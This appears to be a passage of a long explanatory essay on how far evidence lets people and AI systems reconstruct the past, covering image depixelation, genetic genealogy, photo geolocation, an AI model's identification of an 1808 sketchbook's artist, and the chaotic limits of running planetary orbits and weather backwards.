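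Phones and most modern laptops use flash memory, whose cells wear out if rewritten too often. The drive's controller therefore writes new data to fresh cells and may leave the old version in place. In 2011 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried various methods of overwriting single files on flash drives, and 4% to 75% of the contents survived. Ordinary deletion can be more thorough on flash than on a magnetic disk, because many systems send the drive a list of freed cells, which it then clears in the background.

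### One blurred picture, many originals

Pixelating an image replaces each block of pixels with their average. If a strip of four black or white pixels is averaged in pairs and becomes two grey blocks, each block could have been black-white or white-black, so there are four possible originals. With 100 such blocks, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Larger blocks can each have many more originals, with 12,870 for a block of 16 black or white pixels that averages to mid-grey.

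Nearly all of these originals would look like static, so knowing that the picture shows a face rules out most of them, but a great many faces remain possible. PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University presented in 2020, turns a face of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, replacing each pixel with 4,096. It searches the faces that an image-generating model can generate for one that shrinks to the same small picture.

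Soon after the release of PULSE, a program that generates sharp faces from pixelated photographs, somebody gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. The program had worked as designed, because that face also fitted the small picture. Its makers never meant it to identify people and stressed that the faces it generates are imaginary. A better model might recognize Obama, since it would have been trained on thousands of pictures of him. For a stranger, it would have to choose among the faces that fit, and it could be wrong about any detail that the small picture didn't determine.

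Video can sometimes show which original is correct, because a camera that moves slightly between frames averages different groups of pixels each time. Suppose the second frame of the four-pixel strip is shifted by one pixel, so that one block covers the middle two pixels. If that block is white, the original must have been black-white-white-black. If it is grey, two originals remain possible. If nothing moves, every frame averages the same pixels, so extra frames only reduce the noise.

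A short list of candidates can help even more. A picture of 16 by 16 pixels contains thousands of bits, which may be enough to choose among ten suspects, though far too few to draw a face. An investigator can pixelate a photograph of each suspect in the same way and see which is closest to the picture. In 2016 Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that neural networks could recognize people in pixelated and blurred photographs after training on other pictures of the same people. As with anonymous accounts, the investigator may identify the wrong person if the right one isn't on the list.

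Pixelated text is especially easy to recover because there are few possible letters to try. In 2022 the security researcher Dan Petro released a program that guesses a letter, pixelates it and keeps the guess if it matches the censored image. If a solid black bar replaces the pixels rather than just covering them, only the bar's length is left to compare.

### People who never gave a DNA sample

DNA can identify someone through other people's records. Relatives inherit some identical stretches of DNA from their shared ancestors, and the length of those stretches indicates how closely they are related. First cousins share about 12.5% of their DNA on average, second cousins about 3% and third cousins about 0.8%. Consumer testing companies use this to find their customers' relatives.

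In 2018 Californian investigators used genetic genealogy to find the Golden State Killer, who had committed at least 13 murders and dozens of rapes in the 1970s and 1980s. They had his DNA from a crime scene, but it matched nobody in police databases. When they uploaded a profile to GEDmatch, a website where people compare their DNA test results, they found distant cousins of his. Genealogists traced the cousins' families back to shared ancestors, then searched those ancestors' descendants for a man of the right age who had lived in the right places. This led them to Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer. The police tested DNA from his car door and from a tissue he had thrown away, and it matched. He pleaded guilty in 2020.

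In the same year as the arrest, the geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues used a DNA database of 1.28 million people to estimate that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. A database covering 2% of a population would find such a relative for nearly everyone in that population.

Such a small share is enough because people have so many distant cousins. Suppose someone has 200 third cousins, and each is equally likely to be in the database. If it covers 0.5% of the population, the chance that at least one of them is in it is

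1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and if it covers 2%, the chance is 98%.

Erlich and colleagues estimated that a typical DNA match, such as a third cousin, leaves about 850 candidates. Knowing where the target lives to within 100 miles cuts this to about 365, adding their age to within five years cuts it to 33, and adding their sex leaves 16 or 17. Public records usually supply these details, which are the same sort of weak, independent clues as the ZIP codes and birth dates used to identify Americans.

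The databases are much larger now. Ancestry, the largest company, has tested more than 25 million people, and 23andMe about 15 million. Neither lets the police search freely, so investigators mostly rely on smaller databases such as GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA. Even so, investigators had solved more than 500 cases by the end of 2022. For most Americans of European descent, the main protection left against being identified through relatives' DNA is a company's policy or a judge's decision. People from groups that rarely buy these tests are harder to identify.

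DNA from relatives can reveal part of a dead person's genome without any remains. Hans Jonatan, born in the Caribbean in 1784 to an enslaved woman of African descent, escaped to Iceland and died there in 1827. In 2018, researchers at the Icelandic company deCODE used DNA from 182 of his descendants to reconstruct 38% of what he had inherited from his mother. They could do this because hardly anyone else in Iceland had African ancestors, so stretches of African DNA in his descendants almost certainly came from him.

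Descendants' DNA can't provide the parts of a person's genome that none of them inherited. Relatives' DNA also leaves most of a childless person's genome undetermined, because each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA. Even if each parent passed on 23 whole chromosomes without mixing them, one couple could have 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, genetically different children. An AI with both parents' genomes but no trace of the child could list the possible genomes but could not tell which one the child had.

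### What a photograph or recording gives away

Phones often save a photograph's coordinates in the file. Without them, the picture alone may be enough to work out where it was taken. PIGEON, a system that Stanford students built in 2023, identified the correct country for 92% of scenes from Google Street View and placed about 40% of them within 25 kilometres of their true location. An estimate that close narrows the location to about 1/76,000 of the Earth's land surface, which is about 16 bits of information.

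General-purpose models can now do this too. In 2025 the writer Scott Alexander removed the hidden data from a picture of an almost featureless plain and gave the picture to OpenAI's o3, which correctly placed the scene near the Texas-New Mexico border. The best models of late 2026 are probably better than either system. Street View is a fairly easy test, though, because it shows roads, signs and vegetation. No system could place a close-up of a plain white wall unless a distinctive mark on the wall also appeared in another picture.

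A photograph also carries traces of the camera. Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel on a camera's sensor slightly more or less sensitive than its neighbours, which leaves the same faint pattern on every picture it takes. Investigators average many pictures from one camera to isolate the pattern, then look for it in a disputed picture. In a 2009 test on more than a million photographs from 6,896 cameras, Miroslav Goljan, Jessica Fridrich and Tomáš Filler missed about 2.4% of true matches and wrongly matched fewer than one picture in 40,000. The method is less reliable for recent phones, which process pictures so heavily that different phones can leave similar patterns.

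Electrical hum can help date a sound recording. Mains electricity alternates at about 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America, but the exact frequency drifts slightly from moment to moment as supply and demand change. The drift is the same across a whole grid, and recorders often pick up the current as a faint hum. An investigator can compare the hum with a log of the grid's frequency to date the recording or check whether anyone cut a piece out.

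These methods work only if a second trace survives for comparison. Drift in the mains hum can date a recording only if there is a log of the grid's frequency, and a sensor pattern can be linked to someone only if there are other pictures from the same camera. A better AI might make its own log by comparing thousands of recordings whose dates it already knew. It could then date a recording from a period when nobody was monitoring the grid.

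### Telling recovery from invention

A made-up face can look as sharp as a correctly restored one, so the accuracy of a restored image depends on where its detail came from. Most restored images probably combine detail recovered from the original with detail invented from what the model has learned about other faces.

To help separate the two, an investigator can make the program search for faces that differ as much as possible but still fit the blurred picture. If some have glasses and others don't, the picture doesn't settle whether the person wore them. Two more obvious tests don't work. The investigator could shrink the restored face and check that it matches the blurred one, but PULSE's white Obama would pass. Running the program again and getting the same face doesn't help either, since a model with a strong bias will make the same mistake every time.

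A better test is to remove the information and see whether the detail comes back. In 2023 a Reddit user suspected that a Samsung phone was adding detail to its pictures of the Moon. He blurred an image of the Moon until the craters had gone, displayed it on a monitor, and photographed it from across the room. The phone's picture showed craters, which the phone must have added because the image on the monitor had none.

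An investigator can also test a restoration program by blurring photographs whose originals are available, restoring them, and counting the mistakes. The originals must not be in the program's training data, and they should resemble the disputed case, because a program that does well on celebrities may do badly on other people. The test gives an error rate for each kind of detail, since a program could be reliable for the shape of a jaw but useless for scars. In 2024 a judge in Washington State refused to admit a phone video that a murder defendant's expert had sharpened with AI software, partly because forensic video analysts had not accepted the method as reliable.

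The strongest test of a reconstruction is to check it against evidence that wasn't used to make it. DeAngelo's discarded tissue provided such evidence for the family trees, and the sharper scan provided it for the 2023 scroll reading. The test is most convincing when investigators write down their answer before the new evidence arrives. Forged evidence needs other checks, because a forger may plant the confirmation too. If no further evidence survives, a known error rate can show how often the method is right in similar cases, but nobody can find out whether it was right in this one.

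## Can an AI work out what happened from scattered sources?

Historians can rarely answer a question from a single document. They may find a date in one archive and a name in another, and then have to notice that the two belong together. AI models can now make such connections for some questions. The best-documented example is the question of who made an old sketchbook.

### The anonymous sketchbook

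Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, came across the sketchbook in the catalogue of Yale's Beinecke Library in 2022. The artist had travelled in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Of the 84 pages, 34 have drawings or watercolours. Most of these have short captions in distinctive handwriting, but only three have dates. Humphries spent many hours trying to identify the artist, without success.

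In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes giving the problem to GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model he was testing before its release. He thought the task was impossible, but in 22 minutes the model named the Viscount de Chabot, a French aristocrat who had served in the British army. The model also found a reference to a diary of Chabot's journey. It couldn't read the diary, which was in an archive, but it predicted that the diary would confirm its answer.

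### From thousands of candidates to one

According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026), thousands of people travelled that route in the early nineteenth century. The table below starts with 4,000 travellers and applies the clues in the sketchbook one at a time. The numbers are guesses, meant only to show how quickly ordinary clues reduce the number of candidates, and the model may have used the clues in a different order.

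| Clue | People it rules out | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal to Lake Superior | everyone who never made the trip | 4,000 |
| The year 1808 | people who went in other years | 500 |
| Watercolours with written captions | most of the men who paddled the canoes | 40 |
| A first picture of Newfoundland from a passing ship, in a book begun in March | people already living in Canada | 5 |
| Chaudière Falls, at modern Ottawa, on 8 June | people who left Montreal earlier or later | 2 |

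Narrowing 4,000 candidates to two takes about 11 bits of information, but that information didn't include a name. The name came from the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a fur trader in Montreal, who noted on 6 June 1808 that Chabot was leaving for the interior with two other traders, William McGillivray and William McKay. That date fits a visit to the falls on the 8th.

Finding that entry would have been the slow part for a person. Humphries told Business Insider that the documents the model consulted mention hundreds of people, and somebody would have had to check them one by one, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report on the interview, *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026).

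Frobisher's entry still didn't prove that Chabot was the artist. If Chabot had brought a companion across the Atlantic, that person would have seen the same coast from the same ship and reached the falls on the same day, so every clue in the table would fit them both. With only those two candidates left, the chance that Chabot was the artist would be about even.

### What the diary added

The model found the diary through a footnote in historian Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis. Cleveland State University in Ohio held microfilm copies of the manuscript, and Humphries ordered reproductions. The diary's dates and places matched the sketchbook's. On 18 June Chabot reached Fort St. Joseph, on Lake Huron, and wrote "I made a sketch". He described the same view of the fort that is drawn on one of the sketchbook's pages. Geekweek's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała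 autora szkicownika* (2026) reports that the handwriting in the two also looked identical to Humphries, although he says he is no expert.

A standard rule of probability shows how much each of these matches is worth:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if Chabot was the artist) / P(evidence if the companion was)

The matching dates and places don't change the odds, because the companion would have followed the same route. The entry about the sketch is stronger evidence. Suppose there was a 50% chance that Chabot would mention drawing that view if he was the artist, and a 5% chance if he wasn't, since two travellers may sketch the same fort. That makes the odds 10 to 1. If only one person in 50 had handwriting close enough to convince Humphries, the odds rise to 500 to 1, a 99.8% chance that Chabot was the artist.

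The diary could also have proved the model wrong, if the handwriting had been different or if Chabot had spent June somewhere else.

Humphries gave the same problem to Claude Fable 5.2. It also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but didn't find the diary. On the rough numbers above, its answer had an even chance of being right, and Humphries had no obvious way to become more certain.

### What people had to do

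Two people had already done the model's work, though Humphries wrote in his first account that a human was unlikely to be able to replicate it. *The Implications of Fast History* (Humphries, 2026) reports that Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, and his colleague Shawn Patterson had identified Chabot two years earlier, and that Zettek later found the diary. They had been working on an exhibit that people could see only in person and had put nothing online, so the model couldn't have looked up their answer.

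Humphries had unknowingly prompted the two professionals' research. In January 2023 he sent the picture of Fort St. Joseph to Parks Canada, and a historian there passed it on. Humphries says their steps were remarkably similar to the model's. Their agreement with the model is reassuring, but it isn't independent proof, because the same diary is the decisive evidence in both cases. The model was faster, finding the name in 22 minutes, while the professionals took until about the end of 2024, presumably alongside other duties.

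The model also relied on a lot of earlier work by people. Frobisher and Chabot had kept diaries, somebody had microfilmed Chabot's, Yale had scanned the sketchbook, and Reboul had written the footnote. Afterwards, archivists had to copy the film and Humphries had to compare the pages. A stronger AI could probably compare the handwriting better than he did, but somebody would still have to send it the images.

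People still need to check a model's answers, because it can be wrong about sources it has just found. Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book of 1938. The answer led her to an entry about the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, and she confirmed that the entry was real. In a later session, ChatGPT's answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book.

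### Questions with and without a clear answer

The sketchbook was a good problem for an AI because it had one right answer that could be checked. The historian Benjamin Breen thinks this matters most. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he argues that models do best on problems that experts have already defined, where the data are online and somebody can clearly prove or disprove the solution.

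CryptoCellar's *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (2026) lists German radio messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Its late July 2026 update still included one from 10 July 1941, which GPT-6 Astra had broken by late September. An Enigma machine can be set up in more than 10²⁰ ways, but the chance that a wrong setting would turn the message's 82 letters into readable German is far smaller than one in 10²⁰. A solution that makes sense is therefore almost certainly right.

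Breen was most interested in how the model found a way to break the message. That July, researchers had discovered other messages from the same period in Germany's federal archives, some of them in plain text. Frode Weierud, who studies historical ciphers, had posted a note about them, and he thinks the model found it. He can't tell how it got the messages themselves, because the files it cited aren't on his site. The archive discovery had already helped break another message. According to CryptoCellar's *German Army Enigma Messages*, a message from August 1941 that earlier attempts had failed to break was solved on 14 July 2026, after the discovery. An AI with only the old list might have failed to break either message.

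Elon Danziger's test, from December 2025, had the opposite result. Danziger had spent years studying the baptistery of San Giovanni in Florence. *I Asked ChatGPT to Solve an 800-Year-Old Italian Mystery* (Danziger, 2025) sets out his conclusion that Pope Gregory VII led the project after his election in 1073, and that the Florentines didn't build it on their own initiative. He gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the chance to reach the same conclusion, and all three failed, according to Newser's *Why AI Couldn't Crack an 11th-Century Italian Mystery* (2025). Danziger concluded that discovery means drawing new connections, which he considered far beyond what AI could do.

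That claim is hard to maintain now that a model has connected a trader's diary in Montreal with a sketchbook at Yale. The models Danziger tested were also much weaker than the best ones a year later. But his problem was different, because historians already had most of the evidence and he had to decide that some of it mattered more than anyone had thought. He also scored the models by whether they agreed with him. There is no known equivalent of Chabot's diary for the baptistery, so if a future model disagreed with Danziger, it would be difficult to show whether the model was wrong or had a better theory.

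Archaeologists find about 1,500 new Latin inscriptions a year, according to Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts*, and many are missing words. Google DeepMind (2025) trained a neural network called Aeneas on more than 176,000 Latin inscriptions. Given a damaged text, Aeneas searches for inscriptions with similar wording, purpose or setting and uses them to suggest the missing words, a place of origin and a date. *Contextualizing Ancient Texts with Generative Neural Networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2025) reports that Aeneas's dates were, on average, 13 years from the range historians had assigned.

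Twenty-three historians also tested Aeneas. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they found the parallel inscriptions it suggested useful in 90% of cases, and that historians working with Aeneas did better than either alone at restoring texts and working out where they came from. Whalen (2025) quotes a critic, Jason Colavito, who points out that the 90% measures usefulness, not accuracy, and regards the results as a starting point for research. Parallels are also better for recovering what was ordinary. If a mason carved a phrase that nobody else used, and that part of the stone is gone, the other inscriptions will point to the wrong words.

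### When several pasts fit the same evidence

The researchers tried Aeneas on the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. Historians disagree about when he wrote it. Aeneas gave a spread of probabilities with two peaks, a smaller one in the last decade BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20, which match the two main theories. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, Yannis Assael, who helped create Aeneas, calls this a new way of modelling historical uncertainty. If the wording fits both dates equally well, two peaks are the right answer, and only another source could rule one out.

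If two versions of the past were equally likely to leave the same evidence, finding that evidence doesn't change the odds between them, as with the matching dates in Chabot's diary.

It is still not certain who drew every picture in the sketchbook. The handwriting suggests that Chabot wrote the captions, and the diary shows that he sketched the fort, but he might have captioned a companion's drawings on some of the other pages. That is less likely than Chabot having drawn them all, mainly because people usually fill their own sketchbooks. A better AI might be able to settle the question by measuring the pencil strokes in Yale's scans and comparing them with those in the picture of the fort, since two histories that fit the captions equally well may leave different marks on the paper. But if Chabot had copied one picture in his own style from a drawing that is now lost, the scans might be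 the same as if he hadn't.

Searches of this kind also favour people who appear in the records. Chabot was a viscount who kept a diary, and an important trader recorded when Chabot left town. If a servant travelling with him had made the whole sketchbook, and no document named the servant, the same search would still have produced Chabot, with the same matching dates. Only comparing the handwriting would have exposed the mistake. The same problem arises with pseudonymous accounts whose owner isn't among the candidates, but it is worse for the early nineteenth century because most people left so little writing.

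### Records that copy one another

An investigator who finds three sources that agree has to check whether they are independent. Suppose each of three chroniclers is right 90% of the time about some yes-or-no fact, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they worked independently and all say yes, the odds that yes is correct are 729 to 1 (9 × 9 × 9). If two of them copied from the first, the odds are only 9 to 1.

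AI models can add to the copying. In *Generative AI and History in 2025*, the historian Cameron Blevins describes asking ChatGPT for an essay on the scholarship in his field. To summarize one journal article, ChatGPT cited a blog post excerpted from another post, which summarized a published discussion of the article. The article and many of the relevant books were behind paywalls. The essay was still remarkably accurate, but information can be lost at each step.

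凤凰网, Radar Digital and Geekweek likewise all retell Humphries's account of the sketchbook, so their agreement adds very little to his word. Geekweek also wrongly places the crucial footnote in Humphries's doctoral thesis instead of Reboul's. If another article repeats that mistake, its author probably copied from Geekweek. Editors of ancient texts have long used shared errors like this to work out which manuscript copied which, and an AI could do the same for millions of documents. It wouldn't detect a copyist who made no mistakes and changed the wording.

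### If every archive were scanned

Chabot's diary was available on microfilm to anyone who knew to ask for it. If it had been online, the model might have confirmed its answer in the same session. Scanning other records that are not yet online might answer more questions like this one.

Scanning more documents could increase the number of possible findings far more than the number of pages online, because many findings need several documents at once. If a share *d* of all documents is online, chosen at random, the chance that all *k* documents needed for a finding are online is *dᵏ*. Suppose a tenth of the world's surviving documents were online. Online sources alone would then be enough for only 1% of findings that need two documents and 0.1% of those that need three. Scanning everything would increase the first kind a hundredfold and the second a thousandfold.

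Libraries tend to scan whole collections rather than choosing documents at random, so documents that belong together often go online together. The real gain would therefore be smaller for well-studied subjects. It would probably be larger for connections between countries or between obscure collections, which is where the sketchbook's answer was.

Until recently, computers couldn't read most handwriting and transcribing it by hand was expensive, so scanning wasn't enough. *Generative AI and History in 2025* illustrates the change with an Albany merchant's ledger of 1758. An entry for a loaf of sugar gives the quantity as "145", the price as one shilling and fourpence a pound, and the total as nineteen shillings and a penny. Google's Gemini 3 worked out that "145" meant 14 pounds 5 ounces. The arithmetic confirms this, since 14⁵⁄₁₆ pounds at 16 pence a pound comes to 229 pence, which is nineteen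 shillings and a penny. A year later, Humphries had GPT-6.2 Astra correct 8,002 rows of a transcribed ledger against 353 images, which took a few hours. The model used the merchant's own sums to find errors.

Reading documents is now so cheap that most of the remaining cost is in getting them photographed. But a model can overlook material that is already available. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models to explain good forest management, and none of their answers included Indigenous practices, which mainstream research describes at length. A newer model left them out again in March 2026. The models supplied the missing material as soon as she complained, so it was available to them, but an investigator who didn't know what to expect would not have known to complain.

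Universal scanning would help least with people nobody wrote about. The men who paddled Chabot's party to Lake Superior may appear in a company's pay records, and a complete scan might give their names, wages and home parishes. It couldn't show what they thought of the viscount unless one of them told somebody who wrote it down.

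## How far back can the laws of motion be run?

Scientists know the laws that planets, pendulums and weather follow, and can sometimes use them to calculate an earlier state accurately from a later one. This is called retrodiction. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace completed a theory of how Jupiter and Saturn disturb each other's orbits, and used it to calculate where both had been two thousand years before. Babylonian astronomers had recorded Saturn's position in 228 BC and Jupiter's in 240 BC. According to *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012), Laplace's formulas missed Saturn's position by 55 seconds of arc, about a thirtieth of the width of the full Moon, and Jupiter's by 5 seconds.

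Laplace thought that everything else was equally predictable in principle for an imagined intellect with complete knowledge of the present. In his view, a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and only our ignorance makes the two seem different. But he also wrote in *Essay on probabilities* that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intellect. A superhuman AI would get closer to it than people can, but how much closer depends on the effect of small errors in its measurements of the present.

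### A small error in the starting point

In a chaotic system, a small error keeps multiplying. The Lyapunov time, *T*, is the time it takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7 (the number *e*). An error that starts at *ε* therefore reaches *ε* × e^(*t*/*T*) after a time *t*. The calculation stops being useful when the error reaches the largest one that the investigator can tolerate, *Δ*. Solving for *t* gives

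usable time = *T* × ln(*Δ*/*ε*)

How far back the laws of motion can be run grows only logarithmically with the accuracy of the measurements. Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, Lyapunov times, however accurate the measurement already was.

The Solar System is a good test because friction hardly affects it and its laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so astronomers can run it backwards by giving their programs a negative time step. But the orbits of the inner planets are chaotic. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) gives their Lyapunov time as 4.3 million years on average, which agrees with Laskar's rule that errors grow tenfold every 10 million years. The table applies this rule to the Earth and stops when the error reaches 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun.

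| Error in the Earth's present position | Usable time (millions of years) |
|---|---|
| 15 metres | 100 |
| 15 millimetres | 130 |
| 15 thousandths of a millimetre | 160 |
| The width of a proton | 260 |

The Earth is about 4,500 million years old, so even the last and quite impossible measurement would cover only 6% of its history.

In practice the limit comes sooner, because the calculation also has to include everything that pulls on the planets. Even the number of asteroids in a simulation can change the answer. Geologists mostly want to know the shape of the Earth's orbit, which affects the climate, and *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (2024) reports that different calculations of the orbit diverge about 50 million years ago.

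Kaib and Raymond (2024), in *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate*, argued that passing stars shorten the knowable past by a further 10% or so. They found that if one Sun-like star came unusually close 2.8 million years ago, the Earth's orbit could have had a different history before about 50 million years ago, including during a sudden warming 56 million years ago that climate scientists study closely. Zeebe and Hernandez (2025), in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*, repeated the test with a model that also included the Moon's effect and the Sun's slightly flattened shape. In more than 400 simulations, passing stars made no difference over the past 56 million years. A stronger AI could probably resolve disagreements like this quickly, since they are about what to put in the model. It still couldn't calculate the orbit much further back, because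 the reach of the calculation grows only with the logarithm of the measurements' precision.

### Why better data may not help with weather

For the planets, each thousandfold improvement in precision adds the same 30 million years. Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that for weather, each improvement adds less time than the last, because errors grow faster in small features and then spread to larger ones. A mistake about a gust soon becomes a mistake about a thundercloud, and later about a whole storm system.

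Suppose that observing every feature wider than 1,000 kilometres allows a five-day forecast. Observing features half that size adds three days, and each further halving adds only 60% as much as the one before. The total is then

5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days

and no amount of extra detail can extend it. These numbers are invented, but Lorenz's own model gave a limit of slightly over two weeks. He concluded that such a system, though it strictly obeys deterministic laws, is "observationally indistinguishable" from one that doesn't.

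Meteorologists widely accept this idea but have criticized his model, mainly because it used equations for a two-dimensional flow. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also suggest that forecasts may often fail because of errors in large features. If so, better data on those features would improve today's forecasts, though only up to Lorenz's limit. The series above doesn't go on forever, because the viscosity of air smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size the logarithmic formula applies again, but the Lyapunov time is so short that measuring a thousand times better would probably extend the forecast by no more than a few seconds.

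### Why backwards is harder than forwards

Friction makes retrodiction harder still. If a ball sets a pendulum swinging 10 centimetres to each side, and friction halves the swing every minute, then after 20 minutes the swing is about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Calculating backwards means doubling the measured swing 20 times, which also multiplies any measurement error by about a million. An error of a ten-thousandth of a millimetre would make a pendulum that nobody touched seem to have been swinging about 10 centimetres to each side 20 minutes earlier.

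Friction brings different starting points to nearly the same place, which makes the future easier to forecast and the past harder to reconstruct. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors grow about 16 times as fast backwards as forwards in the three equations Lorenz published in 1963 as a toy model of chaos. A measurement accurate enough to forecast such a system 16 days ahead would let an investigator reconstruct only one day of its past.

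Heat is an even harder case. Imagine a tank of still water with warm and cool bands that repeat every centimetre. Heat flows from the warm bands to the cool ones, and the heat equation says that the ripple in temperature shrinks by a factor of

e^(*κk*²*t*)

where *k* is 2π divided by the width of the ripple and *κ* measures how quickly heat spreads, about 0.14 square millimetres per second in water. Running the equation backwards multiplies the ripple by the same factor, along with any error in measuring it. For a one-centimetre ripple the factor is about 30 after one minute and more than 100 trillion after ten. A thermometer error of a millionth of a degree would then become an error of more than 100 million degrees. Even with a perfect thermometer, an ordinary computer's rounding errors, in about the sixteenth digit, would swamp the answer after 11 minutes.

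An investigator who knows the water was never that hot can rule out the absurd answers, but many plausible ones will still fit the measurements. The lost ripple may still affect how the water's molecules move, but thermometers don't measure that.

Because *k* is squared, a ten-centimetre ripple fades a hundred times more slowly than a one-centimetre one, so after ten minutes the factor is only 1.4. A one-millimetre ripple fades a hundred times faster, and its factor passes 100 trillion in six seconds.

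In an ordinary furnished room, the pressure waves from a voice also fade quickly, shrinking about a thousandfold every half second. If that continued, they would be 10⁶⁰ times weaker ten seconds after the person stopped talking. Nobody will ever recover an unrecorded conversation by measuring the air in the room afterward.

Mixing can hide a fact even from someone who has measured nearly everything. In *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers an observer trying to recover many yes-or-no facts about the past after chaos has thoroughly scrambled them together. Suppose there are 100 such facts and the observer obtains 90 bits of information about them. That leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible pasts. Because the scrambling has spread each fact across everything the observer measured, the answer to any particular fact is "yes" in about half of those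 pasts. The observer has 90% of the information but is still guessing about each fact. More computing power doesn't help, because the missing 10 bits aren't in the data.

### Weather models that run backwards

Given all this, it is surprising that AI can work out past weather at all. Hassanzadeh and colleagues used 40 years of global weather data to train one neural network to predict tomorrow's weather from today's, and another to work out yesterday's. The second network goes back a week one day at a time, using each answer to work out the day before.

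The researchers counted a result as skilful if its departures from normal weather had a correlation above 0.6 with the real ones. By that standard, the forecasts stayed skilful for 9.1 days and the retrodictions for 6.5. When they instead ran the equations of a simplified atmosphere backwards, the calculated values grew enormous almost at once.

The network avoids this because it has learned which realistic weather patterns usually come before a pattern like today's. It doesn't reverse the physics, so the absurd pasts that the equations generate never arise. It also uses coarse data, on a grid of about 100 kilometres and in steps of a day, which leaves out the small, fast features where errors grow quickest.

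The researchers trained more networks on the simplified atmosphere to test whether the coarseness mattered. With fully detailed data, the retrodictions blew up as the equations had, and forecasts of the large features became about seven times less accurate. With coarse data, errors in the large features grew about eight times more slowly. An investigator who cares only about large features can therefore do better by ignoring the small ones.

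This improves on running the equations backwards, and stronger models may extend it. But 6.5 days is a short time, and today's atmosphere is no help in working out the weather of 1888.

### Records made along the way

People know a lot about the weather of 1888 because observers wrote down barometer readings at the time. A reading in a logbook is about as accurate now as on the day somebody wrote it, even though the air it describes mixed with the rest of the atmosphere long ago. With regular readings, a calculation only has to cover the hours between one reading and the next, so its errors have little time to grow.

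Combining such readings with a physical model is called data assimilation. The model forecasts the weather a few hours ahead, the program corrects the forecast using the new readings, and the corrected version becomes the start of the next forecast. For a single number, the correction is

new estimate = forecast + *K* × (reading − forecast)

*K* = *σ*f² / (*σ*f² + *σ*r²)

where *σ*f is the typical error of the forecast and *σ*r that of the reading. Suppose the forecast pressure is 1,000 hectopascals, give or take 4, and a barometer shows 1,010, give or take 2. Then *K* is 16/20, or 0.8, and the new estimate is 1,008. Its typical error is about 1.8, smaller than that of either source alone.

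The Twentieth Century Reanalysis, a project of American government agencies and the University of Colorado, uses this method to reconstruct the world's weather every three hours from 1806 to 2015, though its results for the years before 1836 are experimental. Its only weather readings are of surface air pressure, but it also uses estimates of sea temperature, sea ice, sunlight, volcanic dust and carbon dioxide.

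It can estimate wind and temperature from barometer readings because it runs 80 slightly different versions of the weather at once. Suppose the wind off the coast is usually stronger in the versions with lower pressure over New York. A low reading in New York then also raises the estimate of the wind, even if no ship measured it. The spread among the 80 versions shows how uncertain each estimate is.

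Slivinski, Compo and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of the Twentieth Century Reanalysis Version 3*, examined how the reanalysis reconstructed the March 1888 blizzard, which buried parts of New England under as much as 125 centimetres of snow. They show 20 of the reconstruction's 80 versions, and the storm appears in all 20. The versions agree more closely on pressure than on the amount of rain and snow. The average of all 80 puts the storm in about the same place as the weather map drawn at the time.

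The researchers also checked whether the system estimates its own errors accurately. They compared each forecast with barometer readings that the system had not yet used. The actual errors were generally close to the estimated ones, even though the number of available readings varied about ten-thousandfold over the two centuries.

Weather balloons provide a separate check on the reanalysis, which doesn't use their data. The table compares the two on the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, mostly since the 1940s or 1950s. This height is roughly five and a half kilometres, and it rises and falls as weather systems pass.

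| Place | Typical error (metres) | Normal variation (metres) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 25 | 128 | 0.98 |
| Buffalo, New York | 24 | 116 | 0.98 |
| Sydney | 31 | 78 | 0.92 |
| Darwin, Australia | 16 | 21 | 0.69 |
| Niamey, Niger | 18 | 21 | 0.53 |

The error in Niamey is smaller than in Moscow, but it is nearly as large as the normal variation in Niamey, so the reanalysis shows little about how one day there differed from another. It is also less reliable in the upper atmosphere, and in the Southern Hemisphere, where there were fewer barometers. For recent decades, its estimates for the middle atmosphere are about as accurate as a modern forecast three or four days ahead.

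Rocks provide similar evidence about the Solar System's past. Layers of sediment record past changes in climate that depend on the Earth's orbit, so geologists can reject calculated orbits that don't match the layers. Zeebe and Hernandez consider their standard solution reliable to about 58 million years ago with this evidence, compared with about 50 million without it. Rocks are also the main evidence that the warming 56 million years ago began when the Earth's orbit was especially elongated, and calculations are secondary.

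### What stays inferable

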